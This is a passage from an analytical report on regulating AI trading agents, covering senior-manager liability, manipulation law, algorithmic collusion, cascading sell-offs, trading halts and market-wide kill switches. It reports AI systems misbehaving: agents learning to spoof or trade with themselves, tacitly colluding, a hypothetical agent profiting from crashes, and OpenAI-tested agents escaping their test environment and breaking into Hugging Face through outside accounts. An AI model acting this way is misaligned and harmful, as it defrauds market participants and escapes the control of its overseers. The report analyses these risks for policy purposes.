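- keep an approved version that the bank can restore within minutes;
- stop the system from learning during a crisis until someone has tested what it learned;
- require the supplier to announce changes to a bought-in model and keep the old version available during testing.

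The last of these depends on bargaining power. A large bank might get such terms from an AI company, but a firm with 20 employees probably has to accept the standard contract. Its manager can still refuse to use the model. So the premise about foresight and influence is partly true. Managers can foresee kinds of failure and limit how fast a system changes, but they can't foresee what it will learn.

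### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The nearest technology case concerned a computer migration at TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, and did not involve AI or trading. In April 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, over the migration.

TSB was moving from its former owner's computer systems to a new platform. It had outsourced the work to SABIS, the technology arm of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. SABIS relied on its own suppliers. Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of information technology and of designing and managing the migration. He was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, but shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager.

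Several services moved to the new platform early, and each had problems. According to the PRA's final notice, Abarca didn't make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the remaining services. On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests weren't finished. The letter relied on confirmations that SABIS had received or expected from its suppliers, and these came with caveats. Parts of the letter described what the companies still intended or expected to do.

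Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with the letter. The board's papers didn't include the letter. He hadn't checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.

TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress and a joint fine of £48.65 million to the PRA and the FCA, according to the Bank of England.

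The PRA calculated Abarca's fine as 15% of his annual income of £777,357, or £116,600. A 30% discount for settling reduced it to £81,620. The PRA didn't find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. Its policy lets it raise a fine that is too small to deter others, but it decided this wasn't necessary.

The case supports the first two premises. The PRA could identify a responsible person despite the long chain of suppliers, and it didn't need to know which line of code had failed. Abarca could have asked SABIS which tests were complete and what the caveats meant. He also had influence, since he had played a key part in postponing the migration the previous autumn.

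The head of a trading desk could easily make Abarca's mistake with AI. Suppose a supplier writes that the new version of its language model "is expected to" follow the bank's trading rules as well as the old one did. If the head of the desk forwards that assurance without asking for test results, they are relying on an intention. But if the supplier's tests were thorough and the model still found a new way to manipulate prices, the TSB case would give little guidance.

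### How often regulators punish senior managers

In the regime's first years, hardly anyone was punished. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reports that the FCA had opened 34 investigations since 2016 and completed one successful action. Investigations are slow (Abarca's fine came five years after the migration), so this doesn't mean that 33 of the 34 managers did nothing wrong.

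The number of investigations then grew, and by 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open into senior managers and 16 into other people covered by the regime, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. The law firm expected more fines within one to two years.

Other law firms describe the risk to any individual as still small. Linklaters concludes in *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* that only a small proportion of senior managers are under investigation at any time. The FCA relies mainly on firms to make their managers accountable, so Linklaters suggests that firms may face the greater enforcement risk. Ashurst notes a small number of new cases against senior managers but suspects that these managers work at smaller firms. Those firms are less likely to run the largest AI trading systems.

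The kind of case matters as much as the number. Several recent penalties punish dishonesty or silence toward the regulator:

- The FCA (2026) fined Denisz Andras Nagy £324,800 in August 2026 and banned him, after finding that he had failed to act with integrity in wealth management and private banking.
- The FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for not telling it about matters that included an American investigation, according to Mondaq's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*. He has referred the decision to a tribunal, as Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* explains, so it isn't final.

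Penalties like these give managers a reason to be honest, but they give an honest, careless manager little reason to test a trading model. Latham & Watkins say the industry has long waited for an instructive case on the duty of senior managers, which would show what counts as reasonable steps. Citigroup's $444 billion basket could have provided one, because the regime already covered its London business. But in May 2024 the FCA and PRA announced penalties only for the firm.

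### What the threat of a penalty is worth

Suppose a trading system has a 2% chance each year of causing serious harm. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will sanction the manager, and the fine is £80,000, close to Abarca's. The expected penalty is

0.02 × 0.10 × £80,000 = £160 a year

A threat worth £160 won't persuade the manager in the earlier example to delay a release for another month of testing, because the delay would cost the manager £20,000 of bonus.

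The fine may be the smallest part of the loss, though. Suppose a sanction also ends the manager's career in finance, at a cost of £3 million in future earnings. The expected penalty rises to

0.02 × 0.10 × £3,080,000 = £6,160 a year

This is almost 40 times as much, and enough to outweigh a lost bonus of £5,000 but not one of £20,000. For the expected penalty to outweigh the £20,000 bonus, the chance of a sanction would have to rise from 10% to about 32%. If the chance stayed at 10% and only one sanction in four ended a career, the expected penalty would be £1,660.

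An investigation can harm a manager even if it ends without a sanction. If serious harm leads to an investigation 30% of the time, and each investigation costs the manager £200,000 in missed promotions and legal bills, that adds £1,200 a year to the manager's expected costs, more than seven times the expected fine. The 47 investigations open in 2022 may therefore have deterred more than you would expect from the small number of fines.

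Every input except the size of the fine is a guess, and few managers would do this calculation. Many people worry about public disgrace more than a one-in-500 chance would justify, and many do careful work without any threat. But regulators who want the threat to matter would gain more from making sanctions more likely than from making fines a little bigger. Even doubling the fine to £160,000 would raise the £6,160 to only £6,320, while doubling the chance of a sanction would raise it to £12,320.

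### Better controls or better paperwork

A manager who fears a penalty can reduce the chance of harm or the chance of being blamed for it. Both help the manager pass a reasonable-steps test, because a regulator often learns about the steps from documents.

Suppose the manager from the last example collects signed memos saying that every team considers the model safe, instead of running the extra tests. If the memos cut the chance of a sanction from 10% to 3%, the expected penalty falls from £6,160 to £1,848. Proper tests might cut the expected penalty to zero by giving the manager a complete defence. Even then, the tests would be worth only £1,848 more to the manager than the memos, although only the tests make the system safer. If the memos take an afternoon and the tests cost the manager £20,000 in lost bonus, the manager has a strong reason to choose the memos.

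The TSB case shows how a regulator can weaken this incentive. Abarca had a letter from the supplier and a signed statement of his own, but the PRA looked at what the letter said and decided it wasn't sufficient assurance. Managers who expect this have less reason to write empty memos, because the memos won't lower their chance of a sanction. But regulators usually read documents this closely only after a failure.

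The American experience with certificates is less encouraging. Knight's chief executive signed the firm's yearly certificate in 2012, but the SEC found it defective because it didn't say that the firm's controls complied. Signing it also hadn't led anyone to connect Knight's position limit to an automatic block.

A board adviser quoted by Global Relay, which sells compliance technology, says directors nod off when they hear about fines on companies but "sit up and pay attention" when they could be fined themselves. This is plausible, but their attention could lead to an extra test of the system or only to an extra signature.

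Better evidence would come from comparing how often trading systems fail with and without a named-person rule. Britain brought banks into the regime more than three years before most other financial firms, so researchers could compare how the number of algorithmic incidents changed in the two groups. Serious incidents are so rare that three years might not be enough, but researchers could instead count blocked orders and near misses, which are more common, if firms recorded them consistently.

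### Manipulation that nobody intended

A penalty also requires a breach of a rule, and several rules against market manipulation depend on what someone intended. Those rules are hard to apply to a strategy that a system learned by itself.

American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (Peikin and Roller, 2019, *"Spoofing" as Fraud*). In the first American criminal spoofing case, prosecutors could show that Michael Coscia had commissioned a program designed to cancel its large orders. Sullivan & Cromwell reports unusually candid evidence of intent and concealment in a more recent case against Wang, a fund founder, over trading in more than 150 thinly traded securities.

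Byrd's agent had no such instructions, so its developer could truthfully say that the aim was to make money. The agent assigned a higher value to cancelling the fake bids, but a court would have to decide whether a number in a program can count as an intention and, if so, whose intention it is.

The problem extends beyond spoofing. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, writes that American manipulation law has two main requirements: a manipulative act and *scienter*, a guilty state of mind that this law treats as intent. Rauterberg thinks both may be hard to prove for certain kinds of AI. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty under section 10(b), the general ban on securities fraud, and under the wire fraud statute.

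By contrast, European and British civil law depends mainly on effects. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain copied into its own law, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Some other forms of manipulation depend on knowledge. For example, someone who spreads false information breaks the rule only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

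| Rule | What the authorities must show | Does it cover a learned strategy nobody designed? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures | Intent to cancel the order before anyone trades against it | Probably not, unless a person knew about it |
| US section 10(b) | Intent to deceive or, in many courts, severe recklessness | Only if someone knew or ignored an obvious risk |
| US section 9(a)(1), on trades with oneself | Guilty state of mind and the purpose of making trading look active | Probably not, because nobody had that purpose |
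| EU and UK civil rules on misleading orders | An actual or likely misleading signal or artificial price | Yes, unless the firm shows legitimate reasons and accepted market practice |
| EU rules on criminal manipulation | Intention, in serious cases | Probably not |
| UK crime of creating misleading impressions | Intent to create the impression, among other things | Probably not |

In Nandi and colleagues' simulations, Claude Sonnet traded with itself, which can make a market look busier than it is. American regulators would have to prove that such trades were meant to mislead, although Rahman Ravelli notes that some courts infer this purpose when the trades were deliberate. British regulators could focus on whether the trades sent a misleading signal.

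The difference also affects the named person. If an agent's fake orders mislead the market, a British firm may have committed a breach even if nobody intended it, and the regulator can then ask whether the senior manager took reasonable steps. In the United States, the lack of intent may mean that the orders were not legally spoofing, which would leave a registered developer with no spoofing offence to answer for.

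The American derivatives regulator can also charge a firm with failing to supervise its trading diligently, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to spoof. Courts that accept recklessness under section 10(b) might also find it in a firm that trained a profit-seeking agent and never checked for manipulation. And once the surveillance team has shown a manager what the agent does, leaving it switched on starts to look intentional. So the gap mainly protects firms that don't know what their agents are doing, which gives them an incentive not to find out.

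*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a University of Hamburg dissertation, also finds gaps in EU law. It distinguishes four scenarios: AI as a victim of manipulation, harm as an unintended consequence, deliberate misuse by people, and misconduct by an autonomous AI. Existing law fits deliberate misuse best. When an AI acts autonomously, causation, negligence and intent become harder to apply, and liability and enforcement rules are too fragmented across countries to deter misconduct.

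Azzutti would clarify the definition of manipulation to centre on harm, and strengthen administrative and criminal liability. He would also add requirements for AI systems throughout their life cycle, in proportion to their risk, even though this means giving up the principle that financial law treats all technologies alike.

A definition based on harm would make cases easier to prove, but if a misleading effect were always enough, a firm could break the law without doing anything wrong. Large honest orders also move prices, and market makers cancel honest quotes all day. EU law already allows a defence of legitimate reasons, but the firm has to give those reasons, even when its model is so opaque that it may not be able to tell why the order was placed.

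### The Hugging Face attack as a legal example

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction. The attack did not involve trading, but Joseph A. Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk (not the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall), uses it to question whether securities law is ready for such agents.

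Joseph Hall had made the argument earlier in the year, in a series of articles on AI agents. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarises his view that manipulation law assumes an actor who intends to mislead the market. In "The vanishing defendant", he argued more broadly that liability, disclosure and enforcement all depend on being able to attribute conduct to people and assess their intent and control.

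At that stage he treated a system that invents its own manipulative strategy as hypothetical. In September, Joseph A. Hall's *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* asked how regulators could respond if something similar happened in securities markets. Securities law often assumes that an identifiable person made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. Hall asks whether anything could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

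The attack also shows how long it can take to find the organisation responsible. The agents escaped around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs on the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face spent five days believing it was under criminal attack, without knowing whose models were responsible.

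Finding the source of an order on a regulated exchange should be much quicker. Only members and their clients can send orders, and firms covered by RTS 6 must be able to trace each one. An exchange that sees a suspicious pattern can call the firm the same day. So in a market case, the organisation would probably be easy to find, but a person with a guilty mind would be missing.

A named-person rule relies on the agent using its own firm's account. During the July attack, an OpenAI agent got into four accounts at four outside services and used one of them to relay its activity. If a trading agent placed orders through a stolen customer account, the exchange's records would point to the customer. The rule would then identify the wrong firm, at least until someone examined the logs.

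### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that people often blame someone who had little control. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that designed it.

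The Citigroup trader who entered the $444 billion basket could have taken all the blame. The trader did make a mistake, but the bank was responsible for the misleading screen and the missing hard block. Punishing only the trader would not have fixed the screen for the next one.

Jonathan Hall's argument is a good reply in the case of a senior manager. Someone chose to run a complex model when a simpler one was available, and the firm expected to profit from it. A manager with the authority to refuse the model, pay for tests or cap its positions accepted the risk of unpredictable behaviour. It would be inconsistent for the manager to take a bonus for the model's unexpected profits but no responsibility for its unexpected losses.

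The reply doesn't work for people who had no such choice. The staff member on duty didn't pick the model. A certified approver may have two days to examine a system that took a year to build, after the head of trading has already promised it to clients. To test whether the person it is about to punish is a crumple zone, a regulator could ask what would have happened if that person had refused. If the firm would have replaced them and released the system anyway, the penalty should fall on someone more senior.

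Elish's objection is about fairness, but it also matters for control. Punishing someone who couldn't have prevented a failure doesn't make the next one less likely. It could also lead competent people to refuse the job or demand higher pay for the risk, and the firm might stop looking for the cause once it has someone to blame.

The reasonable-steps test protects people with little power, because nobody can reasonably expect a junior approver to redesign the firm's controls. A stricter rule that punished the named person after every failure would give managers a stronger reason to avoid opaque models, but it would also punish more people for failures they had little power to prevent. The reasonable-steps test is fairer, but no individual is liable under it if everyone took reasonable steps and the system still manipulated the market. The firm can still be fined or made to compensate the victims,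 which is a good reason to keep it liable even when its manager isn't.

### Harm beyond the firm's reach

Personal responsibility gives managers a reason to fix what they control. The head of a trading desk can switch off the bank's own agent, retrain it or return to a simpler model. Those steps address a runaway algorithm, an agent that spoofs or a false report to a supervisor, if someone notices the problem.

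Making a named person responsible for a trading agent doesn't cover every loss that the agent takes part in. If 20 banks each run a model that sells after the same piece of news, the price could collapse even though all 20 managers may have tested their systems properly and kept them within their limits. Each manager could show a regulator records of the reasonable steps they took. Tacit collusion is just as hard for a manager to prevent, because there is no agreement to discover.

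A bank's manager could reduce this risk a little by making the bank's agent sell more slowly. But the bank would bear the whole cost of selling later at a lower price, while most of the benefit would go to the other 19 banks.

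## Failures that arise between firms

Trading systems can cause harm together even when each one works as its firm intended. They can learn to compete less with each other, and so all earn more at other traders' expense. They can also sell at the same moment and turn a small fall in price into a crash. Monitor models, human overseers and responsible managers all have trouble detecting and preventing these failures, because each normally sees only one firm's orders and can change only that firm's system.

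### Why holding back can pay

Suppose two funds have trading systems that both correctly value a share at £11.20, while the market price is £10.00. Every 1,000 shares the funds buy raises the price by a penny, and both funds pay the final price.

| Shares bought by each system | Final price | First system's profit | Second system's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and 40,000 | £10.80 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
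| 30,000 and 30,000 | £10.60 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| 45,000 and 30,000 | £10.75 | £20,250 | £13,500 |

In the first row the systems compete, and neither could earn more by changing only its own order. The second row shows what a cartel would choose. But if the systems interact only once, the cartel outcome is unstable, because either could earn an extra £2,250 by buying 45,000 shares instead.

If the systems trade against each other repeatedly, each can buy 30,000 shares as long as the last price was £10.60, and return to 40,000 permanently if it was higher. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A system that cheats by buying more than 30,000 gains £2,250 once and loses £2,000 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, those later losses are worth £38,000, so cheating loses money overall. The systems never need to exchange a message, because each can infer from the price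 what the other did.

Anyone who sells the share that day for an ordinary reason, such as needing cash, gets 20p less than if the systems had competed. The price also reflects only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

### What learning agents did in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether reinforcement learning agents would find such behaviour by themselves. They used a standard model of trading from 1985, in which some traders know what an asset is worth, others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The informed traders were Q-learning agents, like the one that learned to spoof in Byrd's experiment. According to Dou and colleagues' slides, each agent tries to maximise its profit in this round plus the discounted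 value of the rounds to come. It learns what each order is worth by trading, and after each round it adjusts its estimate for the order it just tried:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and ρ is the discount factor.

The agents sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. A common measure of this is the share of the gap between competitive and cartel profits that the agents capture. In the two-fund example, funds making £17,800 each would capture 90% of the gap between £16,000 and £18,000. Hall, the Bank of England committee member who invented Val, says the simulated agents came close to full cartel profits in some environments.

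How the trading agents came to earn too much depended on how much noise other traders' orders added to the price. When the noise was low, the agents learned price-trigger strategies, in which an agent punishes its rival if the price suggests that the rival hasn't held back. When the noise was high, an agent couldn't tell from the price whether its rival had held back, so it couldn't use punishment. The agents still earned too much because they had learned to be overly cautious.

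An agent can learn caution from noise, as a simplified case shows. Suppose random orders move the price by £1 in either direction, raising or lowering the profit on 45,000 shares by £45,000. An agent estimates that buying 45,000 shares is worth £20,000 and buying 30,000 is worth £18,000. It buys 45,000, has bad luck and loses £24,750. If α is 0.1 and later rounds don't count, its estimate for 45,000 shares drops to £15,525. It switches to 30,000 shares, and the error lasts because the agent no longer gets the results that would correct it. With good luck, the estimate would have risen to £24,525, and the agent would have kept buying 45,000 shares until ordinary results brought the estimate back down. Luck affects the profit on large orders more, so the agent tends to give up large orders.

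If every agent learns this way, they all trade less and earn more. Fair Observer's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to "homogenized learning biases", meaning that the algorithms make the same mistake. Dou and colleagues have called it artificial stupidity.

An overly cautious trading agent may be harder to control than one with a price-trigger strategy. The price-trigger agent reacts when another trader competes, and an investigator could look for that reaction. The overly cautious agent does nothing suspicious. Its monitor detects only modest orders, its supervisor sees steady profits at low risk, and the responsible manager probably has no broken rule to report.

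Hall points out that the collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so a given order moves the price further. These effects are why a financial stability committee cares about collusion, which might otherwise be a matter for competition authorities.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and he denies that there was one. This is a fair point about language, and perhaps about the law, but the seller still received £10.60 instead of £10.80.

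Brown is right that people can behave like this too. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, an American stock market that then priced shares in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began using odd eighths, and spreads roughly halved. Investigators later obtained recordings of dealers pressuring others who had narrowed their spreads. Q-learning agents would leave no such recordings, so a similar investigation today might find the same prices and no other evidence.

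A more serious objection is that the agents need a long time to learn. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes it as a study of how the algorithms behave once learning has stabilised. In a 2020 study of shop prices, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning agents took about 850,000 rounds on average to reach that point. A system that trades once a second would need 36 trading days, but one that trades once a day would need more than 3,000 years. Real markets also change while the agents are learning.

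A firm could train its agent in a simulator before release, but the agent would learn to cooperate with the simulator's other agents and may not cooperate with the rivals it meets later. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn, 2022) tested this for pricing agents. When agents with collusive strategies were moved into a new setting, the collusion consistently broke down. It persisted when the researchers restricted the strategies the agents could use, which kept them from fitting too closely to particular rivals. So if all the firms in a market bought similar, simple agents from one supplier, collusion would be more likely to survive the move to live trading.

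Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo simulated market makers that used Q-learning. In their simulations, the market makers charged more than the competitive price, but the mark-up shrank as more of them took part.

The objection about learning time is weaker for LLM agents, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had such agents set prices for competing products. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The study used older models that sold products, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would trade shares.

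The best evidence from outside a laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found that stations which appeared to adopt pricing software raised their margins only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the algorithms had learned to compete less. However, the researchers had to infer adoption from price movements, and a petrol station has far fewer competitors than the seller of a popular share.

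Collusion is therefore most plausible where a few firms constantly meet in the market, such as dealers in a thinly traded bond. FMSB's example of two dealers whose reinforcement learning agents set their own bond quotes fits this description. Collusion is less plausible in a large company's shares, where there are hundreds of traders and somebody will probably buy the other 20,000 shares.

A regulator could look for price-trigger strategies by putting copies of several firms' agents in a simulated market and forcing one of them to trade aggressively for a round. If the others abruptly increase their orders and then return to their old behaviour, they are probably punishing it. This test would require access to the firms' agents, and it would miss agents that are merely too cautious. To find those, the regulator would have to compare the agents' profits with what they would have earned under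 competition, which is hard when nobody knows what the asset is worth.

### How a small fall becomes a large one

Correlated selling doesn't require any strategy. Suppose ten banks each own £100 million of the same share. Each bank's trading system sells its whole holding when the price falls to a preset loss limit, and each £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1% of its starting level. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%.

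| What happens | Total fall |
|---|---|
| The news arrives | 3% |
| Two banks with a 3% limit sell £200 million | 5% |
| Three banks with a 5% limit sell £300 million | 8% |
| Five banks with an 8% limit sell £500 million | 13% |

The news justified a fall of 3%, and the banks' own limits caused the other 10 points, even though every limit worked as intended. Fixed limits are the best protection against a single runaway system, but here they spread the damage from one bank to the next.

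Small differences between firms can stop the chain of sales. If the three banks had set their limits at 6% and the five at 9%, the first sales would still have deepened the fall to 5%, but nobody else would have sold.

More generally, if each 1% fall sets off sales that lower the price by a further *k*%, an initial shock of *s* grows to

total fall = s / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. A 3% shock becomes 6% when k is 0.5 and 15% when k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until the sellers have nothing left or enough buyers arrive.

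AI could raise k by making firms respond more alike. Breeden discussed AI and financial stability in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden's warning that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, points out that human herds are slower and less even because people hesitate, disagree and panic at different speeds.

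Other officials share the worry. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned the same month of herd-like trading, collusion and self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets. It adds that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about trading, since the contacts were also thinking of cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.

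None of the three controls gives a single bank a good way to avoid the chain of sales. If one of the five banks with an 8% limit ignores it while the other nine banks sell, the price falls by 12% and that bank loses £12 million on its £100 million holding. A bank that sells early loses perhaps £4 million. The manager held responsible, who wants to show that they took reasonable steps, will therefore keep the limit, and so will a sensible risk committee. A monitor model would approve the sale because the sale follows the bank's own rules.

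### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its previous close. The programs involved were conventional, so the crash shows that automated trading programs can disrupt each other without modern AI.

According to a joint account published that September by the SEC and the American derivatives regulator, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 in the afternoon. Its execution algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

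High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from fast trading firms that bought contracts and immediately sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under a 9% rule, an algorithm sells 900 contracts when the last minute's volume is 10,000 and 9,000 when it is 100,000, even if firms are just reselling the same contracts to one another. The fund company finished its sale in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, in which traders made some of the decisions themselves, had taken more than five hours.

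As prices fell, many firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could check whether something was wrong. A careful firm would want its system to do this, but the pauses removed the buyers. Some shares then traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because those were the only orders left. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where they had been minutes before.

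People still dispute the cause. The exchange that ran the futures market argued that the fund company's sale was too small a part of the trading to explain the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but many researchers doubt that his orders did much to cause the crash.

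The fund company could have given its algorithm a minimum price, and that control inside one firm would have helped. Market makers would have been harder to control this way, because each would have needed to keep buying during a crash that it didn't understand, and no named manager would want to explain the losses from that decision.

### A trading system that likes a crisis

Hall's imaginary trader Flo would make such a chain more dangerous, because it earns money by predicting what other traders will do. Val buys a share when the price is below its fair value, but Flo sells the share if it expects more selling, which pushes the price down further. Hall notes that fast trading programs already do some of this over short periods, for instance by sending small orders to see how others react.

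When the ten banks had the safer limits of 3%, 6% and 9%, the fall stopped at 5%. If Flo had worked out those limits from past trading, it could borrow and sell £100 million of the share, a position no bigger than any of the banks'. That sale would take the fall to 6%. Three banks would then sell and take it to 9%, and five more would sell and take it to 14%. Flo would have sold at about 5.5% below the starting price and could buy back at about 13.5% below it, making roughly £8 million.

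Flo could cause a crash without being told to. Hall warned that it could learn by itself that turmoil is profitable, and that it would look harmless until a shock came.

Learning agents can also act to influence what their rivals learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. If Flo sells whenever a rival tries to support the price, the rival may learn to stop. Hall adds that agents could develop signals among themselves that people can't interpret. A firm that tested Flo thoroughly in January and changed nothing might therefore have a different system by June, because Flo's rivals had changed.

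Flo is a thought experiment, and Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech given at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises the speech's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about 2025 and the second is about what agents could do.

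### Trading halts

An exchange can interrupt a chain of sales by pausing trading for every firm at once, without first working out whose system is at fault. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover.

The United States now has automatic trading halts for single shares and for the whole market. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

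A halt helps if something changes while it lasts. People can check the news, cancel mistaken orders and find buyers. In the ten-bank example, a halt at 5% would save the market if investors decided during the 15 minutes that the share was now cheap and placed buy orders for £300 million. If all the traders were AI systems running the same models on the same information, they would probably resume selling when the market reopened.

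Badly chosen trading halts can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. When prices approached a threshold, traders rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. A reinforcement learning agent that had been through such a halt could easily learn to sell before the next one.

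Halts also do nothing about tacit collusion, which keeps prices calm and spreads wide.

### Stress tests and disclosure

In a system-wide stress test, a regulator asks many firms how they would respond to the same crisis, then works out how their responses would affect the market. The Bank of England finished its first one in 2024, with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It found that some funds expected banks to lend to them in a crisis when the banks didn't plan to, a mismatch that neither side could have discovered by testing itself.

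Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British finance minister asked the Financial Policy Committee to build on that exercise and, separately, to consider the risks from advanced AI models and agents. Combining the two would be sensible, because a firm can test its AI system on a 10% fall and record its orders, whereas a human trader can only guess what they would do. The Bank could send every firm the same starting prices, collect the orders, calculate new prices and repeat this for 50 rounds. Firms wouldn't need to reveal their models to each other or to the Bank.

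Keeping stress tests up to date with AI agents is difficult. According to Breeden's speech, the length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, and perhaps faster now. If a stress test takes a year, the agents in use when the results come out may be three doublings ahead of those tested.

The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. In April 2026 Breeden told the committee that the Bank was already conducting scenario analysis and simulations and working with foreign authorities, Insurance Journal reports. Simulations are quicker than a test with 50 firms, but they show how the Bank's model agents behave, and real firms' agents may behave differently.

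Regulators could also make firms disclose what their agents try to achieve, but nearly every firm would write "risk-adjusted profit", which was the only goal of the colluding agents in the simulations, and in Val's case the firm doesn't know the exact reward. Disclosing loss limits would be more useful, because a regulator with all ten banks' limits could have seen that eight of them would sell after losses of between 5% and 8%. The banks would have to report their limits in confidence, because if the limits were public, Flo could read them instead of having to work them out.

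### An off switch for the whole market

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (July 2026) reported on the challenges that Breeden had set out for regulators. Firms already need a way to stop their own systems. A market-wide switch, which would stop many firms' AI systems at once, is much harder to design.

An exchange could stop the agents quickly, but only in its own market, and they could go on selling the same share elsewhere. A central bank has a broader view of the market, but it would be slower and has no power over an agent that trades from another country. Firms could agree to stop on their own when a common signal appears. This would be fastest, but it would give every firm the same trigger, and similar triggers made the ten banks sell together.

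Choosing the signal that triggers the switch is just as difficult. A switch triggered by a fall in price would mostly duplicate a trading halt. A more specific signal might be most AI systems selling the same asset, but they will do that after any very bad news. Suppose an AI-driven rout happens once in five years, or about 1,250 trading days, and the signal wrongly appears on 0.5% of the other days. Over those five years, the authorities would stop the market's AI systems about seven times, six of them by mistake.

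They would also need to know which systems to stop. European exchanges can tell which algorithm sent an order, but the identifier doesn't show whether the algorithm used a neural network's forecast. A switch that didn't cover ordinary code that uses AI inputs would miss the most common use of AI in trading, but one that did might stop most of the market.

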